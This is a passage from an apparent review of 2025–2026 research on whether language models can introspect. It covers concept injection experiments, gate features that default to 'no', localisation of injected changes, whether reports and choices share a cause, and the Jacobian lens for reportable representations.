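To check whether an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no". Affirmative answers did not increase. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that the model doesn't claim to detect a thought only to get a chance to talk about the concept.

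Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original one. They asked Qwen3 235B whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and at one setting it answered yes in 29% of its coherent replies. It answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

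So at those layers, a tendency to say "yes" to this kind of prompt could explain the whole result. At other layers, the model reported its own injections more often than it said "yes" to any control question, so this tendency doesn't fully explain the result there.

### An unusual state or an injected thought?

Even a reliable "yes" would not show whether the model had detected the injection itself or just an unusual internal state, because the two always occur together in the original design. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations.

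Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern. They correctly detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. The researchers then let the models choose between a change to the text, a change to their activations and no change. Llama performed near chance and chose the activation option too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed.

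Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular. How much this counts against introspection depends on how introspection is defined. An instruction to be obsessed with a concept presumably makes the model's internal state unusual too, so a model that reports an unusual state in both cases could be right about the state but wrong about its cause.

Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, but object that a much simpler system could give the same reports. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size would detect many injections, although it represents nothing about the state as such. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) are more permissive in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They hold that detecting an internal anomaly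 can itself be introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a rule would count as introspection.

### Detecting a thought without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models and counted detection separately from identification. The rates below are shares of the coherent replies, averaged over injection strengths.

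| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models often reported a thought but named the wrong concept. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and that they name the right concept only when the injection itself makes them more likely to say the word.

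Three further experiments support this. The first replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the concept word. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for detection. The second experiment stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. The third experiment measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. This delay would be expected if continued steering gradually pushed the model from its default guess to the injected word.

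The wrong guesses are weaker evidence. They come only from trials on which identification failed, so they can't show that the model also lacked access to the content when it succeeded. When the researchers injected the concept at earlier layers, stopping the injection before the reply did not significantly change how often the model mentioned the concept, so some information about the content must have survived from the prompt.

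In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied any injection, but its middle layers carried a signal favouring "yes", which the final layers weakened. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

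With the document, the model's choice among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would carry $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. Some information about the concept's content therefore reaches the answer, which the detection mechanism alone can't explain. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection can make the word more likely without the model recognising it as an injected thought. This is the same problem as with "love", and the experiment doesn't resolve it.

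### A default "no"

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced what determines whether Gemma 3 27B reports an injection. They found "gate" features in its MLP layers that promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates a large and varied set of earlier features, which the researchers call evidence carriers. These suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

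The arrangement resembles the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where signs of a familiar name suppress features for "can't answer".

Interventions support this account. In runs with an injection, returning the top gate features to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In runs without one, setting these features to their suppressed values made the model falsely report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates had much less effect on whether the model identified the injected concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they restored the gates.

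A single direction that pushes the model towards answering "yes" can't fully explain how it detects injected concepts. If detection only required a concept's direction to point towards "yes", adding that direction might cause a "yes", but adding its opposite should not. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them, in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

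Models become able to tell whether a thought has been injected only during the training that follows pretraining. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage, the ability first appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone did not produce it.

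Chat training also seems to suppress the ability. Removing the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers also trained a single list of numbers to add to one layer on every trial. On 100 new concepts, this raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without causing false alarms. Because the addition was the same on every trial, it carried no information about whether a concept had been injected, so the model must already have been computing something that distinguishes trials with an injection from those without.

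These results show that detection is more than a bias towards "yes", but they don't rule out Singh and colleagues' objection, because a default "no" that many kinds of disturbance can switch off would work well as a general anomaly detector.

### Reporting where the change occurred

Zou and colleagues gave models a harder test, which a model can't pass just by being biased toward answering "yes". Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and only its first output token counted. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

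| Model | Located the injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The averages combine versions of the task with very different results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time. The researchers also chose the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures overstate performance on concepts in general. Random directions of the same size left accuracy below chance, which shows that the models were not responding only to the size of the change.

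The models' reports of where an injection occurred depend mostly on two groups of attention heads. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether it reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. The researchers tested this division by combining the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. Gemma named the router heads' token in 40.1% of trials and the gate heads' token in 4.9%. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads' outputs still carried a position.

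The models also located some concepts more easily than others. The injected changes were only slightly larger for the easy concepts, but they were a much closer match to what the gate heads respond to. A model may therefore fail to report a large internal change because the relevant heads hardly respond to it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a linear probe could decode with what the model reported. They changed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence was affected, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Identifying the sentence is more specific than detecting that something is odd, but the information needed to do it may be very easy to obtain.

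| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could read the location almost perfectly long before the model could report it. It reached 37.2% even before training, when the network's weights were random. The architecture itself passes traces of a change on to later tokens, so the model only has to learn to use them. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that success on this task doesn't require a general ability to inspect internal computation.

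The model's high score also depends on how the researchers changed its activations. They made the change right after the first layer, at four times the size of a typical activation there. At that depth, the activation contains little more than the identity of the word, so the change was close to garbling the input. A change of the same relative size six layers later reduced the model's accuracy to 37.7%. The researchers had chosen the first setting after seeing which one gave the best answers.

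OLMo succeeded here without any preference training, whereas the ability to answer "yes" or "no" in Macar and colleagues' experiments came with preference training. This may be because choosing one of nine sentences only requires finding the most disturbed one, while saying whether anything happened also requires a standard for what is normal.

### Do reports and behaviour share a cause?

A model may describe its behaviour correctly because it learned the behaviour and the description separately in training. If the report is grounded, the same internal information should drive both the behaviour and the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this using preferences they had created, so they knew what a correct report would be.

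They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines that differed in features such as noise and price. Each character had five random weights $p_i$, and the right choice was the option $x$ with the higher value of

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on feature $i$, and the fraction rescales every feature to between 0 and 1. The training data contained only choices and never mentioned the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

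The model learned to make good choices before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the true weights at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with the implied weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The researchers then used small sets of extra weights to add new characters to both versions of the model. This gave them 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices for the same character, but only one model in each pair could describe its choices accurately. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns using cosine similarity.

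The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. In the inaccurate models, choices depended most on parts around layer 49 of 64, and reports on parts around layer 38. In the accurate models, both depended most on parts around layer 38. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. A test on Qwen3 14B supports this, since training only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced more accurate reports than training all 40.

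The estimates of each part's contribution were approximate, so the researchers also tested them by switching on only the parts of the added weights that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same amount of that behaviour.

This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices share a cause in these models. The two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't yet show this for an individual model. All the accurate models came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so the similarity could partly reflect some other difference between the checkpoints.

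A shared cause for a model's choices and its reports about them is also not enough for introspection in the strictest sense. The model might store facts about Gregor Samsa's tastes and use them both to choose for him and to describe him. Its reports about its choices would then be grounded, even though it didn't represent its own decision process.

### Which representations can a model report?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic propose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that a model can report only a small part of what it represents. To find that part, they developed the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

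A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the outputs are the numbers in the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average this table over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

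Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final activation. The model's output matrix then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally disposed to put into words from what it does with an activation in one particular text.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

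To test whether the J-space is special, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped one concept for another in each part separately. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest, even though the rest contained about 93% of the variation and the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size. Similarly, when they injected thoughts into the model, the J-space part produced most of the correct reports.

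Some of this advantage comes from the method itself, which selects directions for their effect on what the model writes. More surprisingly, models can use information that isn't available in this form. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

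Character counts, which models use to decide where to break lines, show the same separation. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed-width lines, number words were almost absent from the lens, and changing their J-space directions did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the passage. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model can make a quantity reportable when asked about it, at least when it already computes that quantity for another purpose.

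The lens also provides one example of possible progress tracking. While Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and "introspect deeply", the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, though neither was in the prompt or the reply. The researchers did not report swapping these words to test whether the model relied on them. The prompt also fixed where the count would end, so the model could follow its progress from the text. The example doesn't show that the model forecasts the length of an open-ended answer or tracks how full its context window is.

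If the same division applies to confidence, it could explain why probes often predict correctness better than models' own ratings do. A probe can read any part of an activation, while a report may depend mainly on the small part that the model can put into words. Splitting a confidence direction the way the researchers split concepts would test this explanation. It would gain support if the part outside the J-space predicted correctness well but had little effect on the stated rating.

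### From injected concepts to confidence

Concept injection is unlike anything that happens in a model's ordinary use, as Lindsey acknowledges. An injected concept, such as dust, doesn't fit the conversation, and the model may detect it through that mismatch. Low confidence is a normal result of reading a hard question, so it creates no such mismatch. A model could therefore be good at detecting injections and poor at reporting confidence, or the reverse.

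One result hints at a connection between the two. Macar and colleagues found that the direction separating detected from undetected concepts was associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. But it describes the injected concepts, not the model's assessment of its answers. Concepts nearer the "knowledge" end also tended to be more strongly associated with their own names, so the direction may mostly reflect how clearly the model represents a word.

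Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a more ordinary kind of self-report, about whether Opus 4.1 had meant to say something. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it was intended. The model normally described the word as an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model described the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have relied partly on its earlier activations. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that models don't have one general mechanism for introspection.

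The best evidence about confidence therefore comes from experiments on confidence itself, such as the swaps in Gemma 3 27B. Those swaps used naturally occurring activations, but they leave a narrower doubt about what the rating measures. Tang and colleagues found that accurate reports of an internal signal can depend on other signals that usually accompany it. Rubin and colleagues found that training models on interventions reduces this dependence. Confidence usually accompanies a familiar subject and an answer that fits the question. The swapped activation could have carried information about either of these, and the model could have used either to produce a sensible rating.
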